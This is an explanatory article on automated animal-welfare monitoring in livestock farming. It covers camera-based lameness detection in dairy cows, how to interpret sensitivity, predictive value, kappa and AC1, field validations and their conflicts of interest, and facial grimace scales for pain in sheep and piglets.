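# Automated welfare monitoring in precision livestock farming: validity, use and economic pressure

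## What does automated welfare monitoring measure?

Precision livestock farming (PLF) uses continuous, automated measurements from cameras, microphones and other sensors to manage farm animals. A camera above the exit of a milking parlour films each cow as she walks out, and software grades her gait. Microphones in a pig house pick up coughing. A collar with a motion sensor logs how long a cow spends eating, resting and chewing the cud. Some devices, such as platforms that weigh chickens, serve only production. Others produce a number that farmers, and sometimes retailers or regulators, read as a sign of the animals' welfare. Such a number is a welfare proxy, because no instrument measures welfare directly.

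Precision livestock farming took its founding idea from factories. *Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World* (Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues, 2020) quotes an early definition by the researcher Christopher Wathes, who wanted to apply "the principles of process engineering" to livestock. Process engineers keep a chemical plant or a brewery running at its target settings. Wathes's version needs sensors for inputs and outputs, a mathematical model that links the two, a target, and a controller that changes the inputs when the output strays from the target. In a house of meat chickens, the inputs are feed and heat, and the output is weight. If the birds fall behind their growth curve, the controller changes the ration, which it can do without any assessment of how the birds feel.

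Berckmans (2026), in *Precision livestock farming*, gives a looser definition that includes welfare. He describes PLF as a management tool that continuously and automatically collects objective data on production, reproduction, health, welfare and the animals' environment. He stresses the word "tool" because he wants the technology to support the farmer's expertise, not replace it. A lameness monitor of this kind sends a message to a person, whereas a ventilation controller acts by itself. Berckmans also recalls much early scepticism about whether cameras and microphones would work in a commercial barn. The first European conference on PLF met in 2003. Research on the automatic recognition of pig coughs ran from 2002 to 2008 and led to a company, SoundTalks, in 2011.

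Demand for sensors meant to do some of the work of inspecting animals grew as herds got larger. In 1987, half of all dairy cows in the United States lived on farms with fewer than 80 cows. By 2017 that midpoint had reached 1,300, according to *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026), a study for the US Department of Agriculture. Someone who milks 80 cows twice a day gets to know them, but someone who spent an entire eight-hour day looking at 1,300 cows would have 22 seconds for each. Buller and colleagues point out that European welfare rules still make farmers and stockpeople responsible for inspecting their animals, usually at least once a day.

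### Three ideas of welfare

What sensors should measure depends on what welfare is, and people who care about animals disagree about that. In *The shape of welfare*, Werkheiser follows the philosopher Paul Thompson in setting out three conceptions. The first concerns the animal's body, including disease, injury, growth and death. The second concerns its mind, or affective state, which includes feelings such as pain, fear and pleasure. The third concerns its nature, for example whether a hen can nest, perch, flap her wings and bathe in dust.

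These conceptions of welfare can conflict. Hens kept outdoors can hunt insects, which is natural behaviour for them. Their feelings are probably mixed, because they have plenty to explore but sometimes face hawks, and they are at greater risk of injury, infection and predation. In Werkheiser's example from PLF, the trade-off is reversed. Sensors that adjust heat, light and feed whenever a bird shows signs of stress may well calm her, but they leave her in surroundings even less like those where she would behave naturally. He would therefore show shoppers a separate score for each aspect of welfare, on a chart with several axes, instead of a single total.

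Many animal scientists use a more unified scheme, the Five Domains Model, in which nutrition, environment, health and behaviour all affect a fifth domain, the animal's mental state. Mason, Wang and Salak-Johnson (2026), in *Smart Animal Welfare*, conclude that engineers cannot use any single sensor output to represent the animal's overall welfare, because a sensor registers a bodily response or a behaviour. A raised heart rate may come from fear or from play. Even a genuine stress response may be brief and harmless, or it may last for weeks and wear the animal down.

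In practice, PLF mostly measures animals' physical condition. Buller and colleagues worry that health and productivity will end up defining welfare simply because data on them are so plentiful. Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa (2022), in *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare*, note that developers may train an algorithm to treat the average animal as normal and flag departures from it. Such an algorithm would not detect discomfort shared by every cow in a barn.

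Welfare indicators can be resource-based or animal-based. Resource-based indicators describe what the farm provides, such as floor space, bedding, water troughs and air quality. Inspectors can check them quickly, but good resources do not guarantee good welfare, since a cow can be lame even on deep straw. Animal-based indicators, such as gait, wounds and coughing, measure the animal's own condition. Welfare Quality, a European research project that identified 12 criteria for a full assessment, produced the best-known protocol for scoring farms. Berckmans calls it a valuable gold standard that is too laborious, expensive and infrequent to guide daily decisions. The strongest case for PLF is that it could make animal-based measurement cheap enough to do all day. But some PLF tools, such as barn thermometers and ammonia sensors, measure resources, even when sophisticated software analyses their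 data.

### From a sore foot to a treated cow

When a dairy cow on a farm with a lameness camera has an ulcer in the sole of one hoof, six steps separate the ulcer from any relief, and each can fail in its own way.

Some foot lesions do not hurt, or do not hurt yet, and a cow with no foot lesions can still be in pain from a hip or a knee. If a camera misses a painless lesion, a vet concerned with disease would call that a mistake, but someone concerned only with feelings might not, because they define welfare differently.

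Next, the pain has to change the way the cow walks. According to Berckmans, she takes weight off the sore leg, her back muscles work harder to compensate, and her back arches. Researchers compared 20 features of cows filmed from the side, including stride length and the angle at which the hoof meets the floor, and found the curve of the back most informative. But a cow with two sore hind feet can't shift her weight to a good hind leg, and a slippery floor can change the way a healthy cow walks.

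Software then has to turn the film into data. A common method is to locate points on the body, such as the hips, the hooves and several places along the spine, and track them from frame to frame. Dust, changing light and a second cow blocking the view all interfere, and Mason and colleagues give such conditions as one reason why systems that do well in experiments struggle on commercial farms. The software must also identify each cow. Berckmans reports that one camera system for measuring feed intake identified 93.65% of the cows correctly. If a lameness system had the same error rate, it would assign about one score in sixteen to the wrong cow or to none.

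A model calculates a score from the tracked points. It has usually learned to do this from examples in which people graded each cow's mobility by eye (the British scale runs from 0 for sound to 3 for severely lame). If the graders were careless or biased, the model reproduces their errors and, as Tuyttens and colleagues put it, lends them an appearance of objectivity.

A score triggers an alert only when it crosses a threshold, which someone has to choose. A low threshold flags nearly every lame cow, but also many sound ones. Raising it makes alerts rare and trustworthy, but the system then misses cows with a mild limp.

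Finally, a busy person has to read the alert, find the cow, lift the foot and treat it. *Data Fatigue*, an article in the trade magazine Bovine Veterinarian, reports that 90% of American dairy producers in a 2026 survey use measurement tools, and that most of them leave the analysis to somebody else. The alert also may not identify the cause. Mason and colleagues give the example of a cow that spends less time feeding, which could be due to pain, a lung infection, heat or bullying by another cow at the trough, and a wrong guess delays the right treatment. Once money or a target depends on the score, people also have a reason to improve the score rather than the foot, a problem known as proxy failure or Goodhart's law.

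If each of the six links in the chain held 90% of the time, independently of the others, a sore foot would lead to treatment only 53% of the time. A developer who tests software against human gait scores checks only the part of the chain from the film to the score, not whether the cow was in pain or whether anyone came to treat her.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Developers report a system's performance with a few statistics, all of which compare it with a reference standard, often called a gold standard. This is whatever the testers treat as the truth, which may be a trained person's score, a hoof trimmer's record of lesions, or an experimental condition such as the hours after a painful procedure. Sensitivity is the share of affected animals that the system flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected animals that it leaves unflagged. A sensitivity of 83% against a human scorer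 means that the software flagged 83% of the cows that the scorer called lame. If the software flags a lame cow that the scorer missed, the result counts as a false positive.

Farmers mostly want to know something else, namely how likely it is that a flagged cow is really lame. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence, the share of the herd that is affected:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

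Berckmans gives figures for a system that judged lameness from the arch of a cow's back. With one threshold for all cows, it had a sensitivity of 83% and a false positive rate of 22%, which is a specificity of 78%. In a herd of 1,000 cows, 100 of them lame, it would flag 83 of the lame cows and miss 17. It would also flag 198 of the 900 sound ones. A farmer who checked all 281 flagged cows would therefore find that 83 were lame, a positive predictive value of 30%. If 300 of the 1,000 were lame, the system would flag 249 lame cows and 154 sound ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 62% because lameness is more common in that herd, even though the system is no more accurate.

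A separate threshold for each cow helps, because cows differ in how they normally stand and walk. Berckmans reports a sensitivity of 91% and a false positive rate of 6% with individual thresholds, which would raise the predictive value to about 63% in the herd with 100 lame cows. His numbers need some caution, because he describes the fall in the false positive rate from 22% to 6% as four percentage points, when it is 16.

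Continuous monitoring repeats a test so often that even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. If specificity is 99% for each cow on each day, a herd of 1,000 sound cows will generate an average of ten false alerts a day.

Test results also depend on which animals the testers use. Internal validation tests a system on the same animals or farms used to build it, and external validation tests it on different ones. Results can differ greatly between the two, because a model may learn something that happens to accompany the condition it is meant to detect in its training data. Tuyttens and colleagues retell the story of a student project to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. The program did very well, but it had learned to detect snow, which appeared in nearly all the wolf photographs.

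Software meant to detect lameness can learn to rely on the barn background instead. If most of the lame cows in a training set came from one farm with a dark floor, dark floors would predict lameness. Filming the same animals repeatedly creates a subtler version of this problem. Berckmans cites a dataset of 223 videos from 90 cows, in which image analysis correctly classified 91% of the lame ones. With more than two videos per cow on average, a random split could easily put the same cow in both the training and the test set, and the software might then recognise the cow instead of her limp. This may not have happened here, but the possibility is a reason to ask how many new cows, and especially how many new farms, a system was tested on. Most of the commercially available dairy welfare systems in Tuyttens and colleagues' review had not been tested on any.

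### Which sensors farms have bought

Farmers first adopted sensors for production. Electronic feeding stations for sows, automatic scales for chickens and milking robots all spread before any technology aimed chiefly at welfare. In dairy farming, the early success was detecting heat, the short fertile period in which a cow must be inseminated. Cows move more when in heat, so a step counter on the leg can detect it, and Tuyttens and colleagues report that commercial sensors do so at least as well as a human observer. They also cite a 2016 count of at least 11 motion-sensor systems on the market for detecting heat and two sensors for detecting lameness.

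*A Survey of Italian Dairy Farmers' Propensity for Precision Livestock Farming Tools* (Abeni, Petrera and Galli, 2019) found that 48.6% of farms had automated heat detection. Only one farm (0.2%) had automated monitoring of locomotion, though half of the farmers said they would like such a system. The survey used interviews from 2016 with 490 farmers, all in the province of Cremona, one of the most intensive dairy districts in the country, so its figures describe Cremona rather than Italy as a whole. Heat detection was far more common in herds of over 200 cows (73.8%) than in herds of 100 or fewer (20.9%), and more common where each worker had more cows to look after. When asked what would encourage them to buy, 98.6% of farmers gave higher profits the top mark.

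Those figures are a decade old, and newer ones are patchy. *Smart Enough?* (Lamanna, Muca and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of Italian dairy farms that found sensor collars on 52.8%, pedometers on 18.9% and sensor ear tags on 7.5%. Only 53 farms took part, recruited through Instagram and a livestock magazine, and more than six in ten respondents were 35 or younger, so the sample is skewed toward keen adopters. Lameness detection was among the functions respondents most wanted in their next device.

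*The state of digitalisation in EU agriculture* (2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a more sober picture. It draws on a much larger survey, conducted in 2024, of 1,444 farms of all kinds in nine EU countries. Among the livestock farms, 18% had cameras in the barn, 14% had milking robots and 6% had sensors that monitor behaviour. Even the 18% probably overstates automated monitoring, because a barn camera may only send video to the farmer's phone.

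The share of New Zealand dairy farms using wearable sensors rose from 3% to 16% in five years, according to Rural News Group's *2024/25 Dairy Statistics*. *Milking practices and technology use*, a report on a 2023 survey by the industry body DairyNZ, found that large farms led adoption. That would explain how about a million of the country's cows now wear a sensor, a figure reported in DairyNews.today's *Wearable Technology Revolutionizing Dairy Farming Efficiency and Management*.

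There is little data on how many US farms use automated monitoring. In a 2014 study by USDA APHIS, the federal animal health service, 8.6% of dairy operations used electronic heat monitoring. The federal survey that McFadden and Raff rely on found milking robots on 3% of dairy farms in 2021 but did not cover activity monitors. Among the producers in Bovine Veterinarian's account, use of health-monitoring technology fell by six points in 2026 but stayed above its 2024 level. Only 46% of these producers expected to make a profit in 2026.

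All of these counts cover dairy cows except the EU survey, which groups livestock farms together, so none gives a separate figure for pigs or chickens. A count of collars also doesn't show whether a farmer uses them to look for illness or only to detect when cows are in heat.

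## How well do cameras detect lameness in dairy cows?

On working farms, cameras detect lame cows about as well as a trained vet who watches the herd walk past, but both miss many serious cases. In a test on British farms, the camera missed 47% of the cows with severe foot lesions and the vets missed 40%. Published accuracy figures often look much better. *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals* (Hudson, Nicodemus and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies of automated lameness detection, reports accuracies from 70% to 98%. Much of that spread comes from which cows the testers filmed and who judged whether they were lame.

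### From two seconds of film to a score

CattleEye, a Belfast company, uses an ordinary security camera above the passage where cows leave the milking parlour. Farmers Weekly's *How a low-cost camera improves lameness detection for dairy farm* describes a 1,000-cow farm in Cheshire where such a camera hangs four metres up.

*Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system for automatic detection* (Anagnostopoulos, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system turns video into a mobility score. The video goes to the company's servers, where the software needs at least 40 frames, or two seconds, of each cow. The software outlines her body, follows it from frame to frame, then identifies her by her coat pattern and head shape, using information from the herd's enrolment. It then marks reference points on her body and stores their coordinates for every frame in a table.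 A convolutional neural network, which learns to recognise local patterns in a grid of numbers, processes the table, and a final stage condenses the result into a single score from 0 (good mobility) to 100 (very poor).

A score below 25 on this scale corresponds to grade 0 on the British mobility scale, 25 to just under 50 to grade 1, 50 to just under 75 to grade 2, and 75 or more to grade 3. Grades 2 and 3 count as lame, so the threshold for lameness is a score of 50. A cow milked two or three times a day can get 14 to 21 scores a week, and the testers compared the weekly average with a vet's grade.

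CattleEye has not disclosed its reference points or the design of its network, as Szyc, Hebda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows*, so outsiders can't inspect the intermediate steps of this process.

An overhead camera has a clear view of a cow's back but a poor view of her legs. Filming from the side shows the legs and the arch of the spine, but it takes more space, and fences or other cows can block the view. In *Lameness detection in dairy cows using pose estimation and bidirectional LSTMs*, Russello, van der Tol and colleagues (2025) filmed 98 cows from the side on an outdoor walkway. Their software tracked nine points: the four hooves, two on the head and three along the back. Each point has a horizontal and a vertical position, so every frame becomes 18 numbers. A sequence model (an LSTM, or long short-term memory network) processes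 the frames in order, keeping a running memory of earlier frames. A second LSTM processes them in reverse, and the classifier combines the two, without researchers having to specify signs such as a bobbing head or a short stride.

This model classified 85% of the videos correctly, compared with 80% for an earlier method that used six gait traits the researchers had chosen by hand. The team never put videos of the same cow in both the training and test sets, so the model could not score well by recognising individual cows. But every cow used the same walkway, and 129 of the 272 videos showed lame cows, a far higher share than on most farms. The team also tuned the model's settings on the same splits it used for testing, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy slightly.

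Szyc and colleagues used more varied footage, 832 side-view videos from five commercial barns in Poland. Their software told healthy cows from lame ones with 82% accuracy, compared with 87% for human experts. The experts had graded the cows from 1 to 7. For this comparison, the researchers counted grades 1 to 3 as healthy and grades 6 and 7 as lame. They left out grades 4 and 5, the borderline cows on which a farmer would most want a second opinion.

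A 3D camera records how far away each point is, so software can measure the height and curve of a cow's back directly. In *Lameness detection in dairy cows from overhead view*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2025) mounted a 3D camera above a passage on a very large farm in Inner Mongolia. They tracked eight points from the head to the base of the tail and sorted cows into sound, mildly lame and severely lame with 91% accuracy. Two experts had selected the cows beforehand, including only those whose grade they agreed on, and the three groups were nearly equal in size. The team also excluded footage of cows that stopped, ran or slipped, but a commercial system has to score those cows too, or at least flag them as unscorable.

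Nedap's SmartSight, which is already on sale, uses a 3D camera and processes the images on the farm. Ag Alert's *Vision tech allows dairies to identify lameness early* reports that the system identifies cows from electronic ear tags, Nedap collars or the parlour's own records, so it doesn't need to recognise their coat patterns.

### The CattleEye tests

Anagnostopoulos and colleagues at the University of Liverpool ran their pilot on three farms in the winter of 2020–21. A vet who specialised in lameness visited each farm about once a week and graded the whole milking herd as it left the parlour. The vet did not see the system's scores, and the company did not see the vet's. This produced 6,040 pairs of scores. After the researchers reduced both scales to "lame" or "not lame", the two scores matched in 87% of pairs.

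Their totals were also close, with the vet calling cows lame 732 times and the system 862 times. But the vet gave the worst grade 88 times and the system only 12. Averaging may explain part of this gap, since a few ordinary scores in a week will pull the average below 75 even if one score is very bad.

The group also had foot-trimming records for 84 cows. The system flagged 52% of those with potentially painful lesions and the vet flagged 29%, and the paper describes the system as more sensitive than a trained vet. The published percentages correspond to 11 and six of 21 cows with such lesions. A difference of five cows is weak evidence for that claim, and the vet raised fewer false alarms.

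A larger study, *Evaluation of a fully automated 2-dimensional imaging system* (Siachos, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), did not repeat that result. Many of the researchers were from the same Liverpool group. The study covered 11 British farms and used four vets and 42 scoring sessions to collect 40,116 pairs of scores. A vet also recorded the foot lesions of 2,515 cows at trimming, and 758 of these had received a human mobility score one to three days earlier. For severe lesions, the system had a sensitivity of 0.53 and a specificity of 0.74, both slightly lower than the human scorers' 0.60 and 0.78.

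*Evaluation of a fully automated video surveillance system for cattle lameness detection*, an interim report on eight farms by Siachos, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, had put the system's sensitivity for severe lesions at 0.40 and its specificity at 0.88. The later figures show much higher sensitivity but also more false alarms. Adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1 gives 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect test. The result is 0.28 for the interim figures and 0.27 for the final ones.

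### Why the same scores look both poor and excellent

Siachos and colleagues report two measures of how well the system agreed with the vets on which cows were lame. Cohen's kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38, which is usually labelled only "fair". Gwet's AC1 for the same cows was between 0.76 and 0.83, which they describe as substantial to almost perfect.

Raw agreement is a poor guide when most cows are sound, because two scorers who wrote "sound" next to nearly every cow would agree nearly every time. Kappa and AC1 both correct for this with the same formula:

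coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

They differ only in their estimate of chance agreement. Suppose a vet and a camera each score 1,000 cows, with these invented but realistic results:

| | Vet: lame | Vet: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera: lame** | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| **Camera: sound** | 60 | 780 | 840 |
| **Total** | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

They agree on 840 cows, or 84%. To estimate chance agreement for kappa, we assume that each assigns labels at random but keeps the same totals. Both would then label 0.12 × 0.16 of the cows "lame" and 0.88 × 0.84 "sound", which adds up to 0.758. Under this assumption, chance accounts for most of the 84% agreement, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.758) ÷ (1 − 0.758), or about 0.34.

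AC1 estimates chance agreement from the average share of cows called lame. Here that share is 14%, so chance agreement is only 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.241, and AC1 is about 0.79. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, AC1's chance term can never exceed 0.5, however rare the condition. Kappa's can approach 1, so kappa may be low even when two scorers agree on almost every animal, a problem statisticians call the kappa paradox.

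Anagnostopoulos and colleagues prefer AC1 for that reason, and they have some support. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), a team that included Gwet, compared kappa and AC1 on psychiatric diagnoses in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* because of well-documented problems with kappa. The verbal labels are harder to defend. Landis and Koch, who devised them for kappa, admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa and AC1 values are not comparable, so the labels should not be applied to AC1, and "almost perfect" is a poor description of an AC1 of 0.83.

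The table is more useful than either coefficient. It shows that the camera flagged half of the 120 cows that the vet called lame. Real data are similar. In the pilot, a second vet scored some of the herds, and the system and the second vet each flagged 51% of the cows that the first vet called lame.

### What one alert is worth

Suppose that 100 cows in a herd of 1,000 have severe lesions. With the sensitivity and specificity Siachos and colleagues found, the system would flag 53 of them and miss 47. It would also flag 234 (26%) of the other 900 cows. So 53 of the 287 flagged cows would have a severe lesion, a positive predictive value of 18%. Choosing cows at random would give 10%. The human scorers would do a little better, since 60 of the 258 cows they flagged would have a severe lesion, or 23%.

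The assumed 10% has some support, since 9.6% of the 991 cows in the interim report had severe lesions. But those cows were at trimming sessions, and some were there for treatment rather than a routine trim. The share in a whole herd is probably lower, which would reduce the predictive value.

However, many of the "false" alerts would still help someone who wants to catch lesions before they become severe. The interim report gives results for two definitions of a lesion, one limited to severe cases and a broader one that includes moderate cases. Under the broader definition, 43.6% of cows were affected. Based on the report's figures, 1,000 cows would generate about 145 alerts: 38 for cows with severe lesions, 62 for cows with moderate ones and 45 for cows with neither. But the system missed 77% of the cows with a moderate or severe lesion.

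### Scores over weeks

The camera's main advantage is that it scores each cow at every milking. A cow may walk oddly once because she is in a hurry or another cow has pushed her, which distorts that score. If these errors are independent, averaging 14 scores cuts the typical error to about a quarter of its size. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that recur at every milking, such as those caused by a harmless quirk of gait that the software scores as a limp, or by a lesion that doesn't change how the cow walks.

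The sensitivity of 0.53 already came from weekly averages, while the vets saw each cow only once. Siachos and colleagues then tried four summaries of the scores from the 30 days before trimming: the average, the highest, the lowest, and the share in the lame range. With the best threshold for each summary, the system was more sensitive than the vets.

For example, the dairy trade site The Bullvine reports, in its account of the full paper, that flagging every cow with more than 11.9% of her scores in the lame range raised sensitivity for severe lesions to 0.76. A cow milked twice a day has 60 scores in 30 days, so she would need only eight lame scores to be flagged. The Bullvine does not give the specificity, which is needed to tell whether the rule is an improvement. If specificity stayed at 0.74, the predictive value in the herd of 1,000 would rise from 18% to 25%. If it fell to 0.60, the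 predictive value would drop to 17%, with 360 false alerts. The best thresholds for these cows may also not be the best for another herd.

In the same records, cows with severe lesions at trimming had higher scores than cows with mild or moderate lesions, starting 23 days before the trim. In a smaller group of 143 cows, those that had severe lesions at their early-lactation trim had scored higher throughout the first 60 days after calving.

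The Bullvine's headline on the 23-day result was "AI spots lame cows 23 days before humans", which goes well beyond it. The researchers already knew which cows had severe lesions when they looked back and compared group averages. They did not show that the system could have picked out those individual cows 23 days ahead, or that a person watching every day would have taken longer. (Whether farms with the camera end up with fewer lame cows is a separate matter, on which FarmingUK's *Autonomous detection system reduces lameness four-fold, study says* reports a Liverpool trial.)

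Cows with lesions have higher camera scores on average than cows without them, but the two groups overlap a great deal. *Descriptive evaluation of a camera-based dairy cattle lameness detection technology* (Swartz, Shepley and colleagues, 2023) followed weekly camera scores on three farms. Among cows trimmed around the end of their lactation, median scores were 37 to 38 for those that had never had a lesion. Cows with a first lesion had medians of 43 to 47 over the four weeks before diagnosis, and the middle half of that group spread over 16 to 26 points. These medians were still below 50, the score at which CattleEye counts a cow as lame. The median for cows with digital dermatitis, an infection of the skin around the hoof, peaked at only 42.

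The system also missed more lesions in younger cows. According to The Bullvine, its sensitivity for moderate and severe lesions was 12–26% in cows in their first lactation and 46–69% in cows in their fourth or later. Human scorers' sensitivity was 21% and 58% for the same groups, so a farmer who relies on either method will mostly be treating older cows.

### When the vet is wrong

All comparisons with human scores assume that the human is right. But UBC Dairy Centre's *Reimagining Lameness Assessments on Farm with Elo-rankings, crowd workers, and AI* (2025) states that experienced assessors often disagree about the same cow, and that one assessor will often grade the same video differently on another day. Hudson and colleagues cite a study by Thomsen in which weighted kappa between observers ranged from 0.24 to 0.68. Training the observers raised the mean only from 0.48 to 0.52.

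In the Liverpool pilot, two vets trained by the same expert agreed on 88% of 903 cows, with a kappa of 0.41. The system's kappa was 0.37 with one vet and 0.32 with the other. The Bullvine reports a kappa of 0.27 between human scorers in the 2025 study. The system's low kappa is therefore fairly ordinary for mobility scoring, but agreeing with a vet as often as other vets do is also a modest achievement.

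An unreliable reference also makes accurate software look inaccurate. In a herd of 1,000 with 150 lame cows, for example, a camera could identify every lame cow without a single false alarm. If the vet who checks it finds 105 of the lame cows and wrongly calls 60 sound ones lame, the camera will have flagged only 105 of the vet's 165 "lame" cows, and its published sensitivity would be 64%. An unreliable reference can also make software look more accurate than it is, because software trained on a vet's grades may repeat the vet's mistakes.

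To get better labels, the group at the University of British Columbia shows people videos of two cows and asks which one is more lame, which is easier than grading each cow. The Elo method, which chess federations use to rate players, then turns many such comparisons into a scale. This could make the labels more consistent, but ranking how cows walk still doesn't show which of them are in pain.

Lesions are a better check because they don't depend on anyone's judgment of gait, and trained people can agree on them. Two hoof trimmers in *Associations Between Locomotion Scores and Specific Claw Lesions in Dairy Cows* had reached a weighted kappa above 0.82 in an earlier reliability test. But lesions and lameness are different things. Logan, McAloon and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity and specificity of mobility scoring for the detection of foot lesions*, lifted all four feet of 595 randomly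 chosen cows on 12 Irish farms and found lesions in 54% of the cows. Human mobility scoring detected 18% of the cows with lesions and only 43% of those with severe lesions, though it rarely flagged a cow without lesions.

RCVS Knowledge's *Sensitivity and specificity of mobility scoring for the detection of foot lesions*, a summary of the same study, adds that 43% of the cows with a perfect mobility score had at least one lesion. Some of those lesions were probably painless. Others may have hurt without causing a visible limp, as cattle often hide weakness. Logan's team judged the lesions by appearance alone, so the study can't show which ones were painful.

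AHDB, the British levy board whose mobility scale most of these studies use, addresses both problems in its *Position statement on the use of automated detection methods for lameness*. It recommends validating detection methods against mobility scores and lesions together. It also recommends letting farmers adjust sensitivity and specificity for their lists of cows to check. That makes sense, because a farm with a hoof trimmer on site every week can handle many more false alerts than one that sees a trimmer every other month.

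### Rival cameras and outside testers

An earlier 3D system showed the trade-off between missed cows and false alarms, matching human sensitivity by calling many more cows lame. In 2018, *Performance of human observers and an automatic 3-dimensional … locomotion scoring method* compared the system with two human observers. The system flagged 72–74% of the cows that an observer called lame, about as many as the other observer did. But it agreed on only 65–68% of the cows that an observer called sound, while the other observer agreed on 88%.

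CattleEye has had close ties to the researchers who tested its system, which may concern buyers. The company funded the Liverpool pilot, joined discussions of its design and approved the final manuscript, but had no part in collecting or analysing the data. Innovate UK, a government funding agency, paid for the work in the interim report. In *Knowledge Transfer Partnerships secured in Engineering, Cattle Health, and Circular Fashion*, the University of Liverpool then announced a two-year partnership between CattleEye, by then part of the equipment maker GEA, and two of the researchers who had evaluated its system. One stated objective was to increase the company's customer base rapidly. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the group did publish figures in which its vets outperformed the camera.

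The other main set of field tests comes from the University of Minnesota, but its researchers have also worked with CattleEye. *An evaluation of early intervention protocols based on camera-based autonomous mobility score* (Cramer, Shepley and colleagues, 2022) lists three CattleEye employees as co-authors.

Two of the Minnesota researchers have since compared two commercial cameras in *Dairy cattle lameness scoring systems, measures of agreement and diagnostic test evaluation* (Poudel, Shepley and Cramer, 2026). The team collected daily scores from both cameras between April 2025 and January 2026, while a human scorer graded the cows every two weeks. They call the systems A and B and don't name the makers, so farmers can't use the results to choose between products.

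System A flagged 47% of the cows that the scorer called lame, and system B flagged 51%. Both had a specificity of about 79%. Just over a quarter of the cows were lame, so slightly fewer than half of all alerts would have been for cows the scorer also called lame. The two systems did not agree especially well with each other either. One system's scores were on average 10 points higher than the other's, so the same score does not mean the same thing on both.

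For severe lameness, Poudel and colleagues report "near-perfect agreement" between each camera and the scorer, with AC1 values of 0.97 and 0.96, but camera A detected only 34% of the severely lame cows and camera B 38%. Fewer than 3% of the cows were severely lame, and when a condition is that rare, AC1 can be high even if a camera misses most cases. If 2.5% of a herd is severely lame, a camera that never flags severe lameness will agree with the scorer 97.5% of the time, which gives an AC1 of 0.97 and a kappa of zero.

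## Can software recognise pain and distress from faces and calls?

Software can score a sheep's face much as a trained person would, and it can often separate pigs' calls in bad situations from their calls in good ones. It is much less certain that either kind of system recognises pain or distress. When a camera flags a lame cow, a vet can check her foot for a lesion, but nobody can directly observe what an animal feels. Researchers therefore label training examples as "pain" or "distress" from indirect evidence, usually what was happening to the animal or how an expert read its behaviour. The software may then learn some other feature that those examples share.

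### What people look for in a face

Clinicians use facial expressions to assess pain in people who cannot speak. Viscardi, Hunniford and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a Piglet Grimace Scale to Evaluate Piglet Pain*, date the first grimace scale for animals to 2010, when researchers introduced one for mice. Scales for rats, rabbits, horses and sheep followed. To use a grimace scale, the scorer grades a few specific changes in the face (usually 0 if absent, 1 if moderate and 2 if obvious) and adds up the grades.

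The Sheep Pain Facial Expression Scale has a maximum score of 10 and covers five items: narrowed eyes, tight cheeks, ear position, lip and jaw profile, and nostril shape. Researchers in a bone-healing study, *First steps in the development of an ovine proximal phalanx fracture*, used the total score to decide how to treat their laboratory sheep. A score of 4 or 5 meant more or different pain relief. At 6 or above, they planned to euthanise the sheep if changing the drugs had no effect.

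Viscardi and colleagues' piglet scale has three items (narrowed eyes, a bulge of the cheek and nose, and ear position) and a maximum score of 5. The Cow Pain Scale covers the ears, facial expression, the position of the head and back, how attentive the cow is, and how she responds to someone approaching, so a camera that films only her head can't complete it. *Pain Management in Farm Animals*, a review, notes that the suggested threshold for treatment, 3 points out of 10, is a subjective choice with no statistical basis.

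To validate a scale, researchers usually compare animals' faces before and after something expected to cause pain. A 2025 review, *How facial expressions reveal acute pain in domestic animals*, describes sheep whose average score on another scale, the Sheep Grimace Scale, rose from 0.6 to 1.9 within six hours of surgery on a leg bone and stayed high until day 17. Researchers can also compare faces as sick animals recover. *Evaluation of Animal-Based Indicators to Be Used in a Welfare Assessment Protocol* reports that ewes with foot rot or mastitis showed facial expressions of pain, which faded as treatment worked.

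Scorers can agree with each other and still be wrong about the animal. In *The Sheep Grimace Scale as an indicator of post-operative distress and pain*, agreement between scorers was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they correctly sorted only 68.2% of the pictures into before and after surgery. Their errors were more often false alarms than misses. The sheep may also not have been in pain after surgery. They were lame, but the researchers found no evidence of pain when they felt the leg, so the leg may just not have worked properly.

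Pain relief provides a stricter test because it should reduce pain without changing the wound. Viscardi and colleagues studied 19 five-day-old piglets due for castration and tail docking. Before surgery, the piglets received the painkiller meloxicam, a numbing cream, both, placebo versions of both, or nothing. Two people then scored pictures of the piglets' faces without knowing the treatment or when each picture was taken. The full set of 627 faces excluded piglets that were lying down to sleep, because tiredness also changes the face. Scores were higher immediately after surgery, and again three to five hours later, than at seven hours, but piglets given pain relief scored no lower than the rest.

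The drugs may not have worked, since they also failed to reduce pain-related behaviour overall, or the scale may respond to something other than pain. The groups had only two to five piglets each, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had also chosen the three facial changes by looking through pictures of these same piglets, which makes this an internal validation. An earlier pilot by Di Giminiani, Brierley and colleagues (2016), *The Assessment of Facial Expressions in Piglets Undergoing Tail Docking and Castration*, was about as small, with eight tail-docked and 15 castrated piglets.

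### From a picture to a pain score

In *Development of an Automated Pain Facial Expression Detection System for Sheep*, McLennan and Mahmoud (2019) argued for automation because sheep are prey animals that tend to hide illness, and shepherds with large flocks have little time to watch each one. *Faces of time*, a history of the field, describes a 2018 neural network, trained on more than 5,700 images, that judged with 94% accuracy whether a mouse was in pain, but sheep on a hillside are harder to photograph than laboratory mice.

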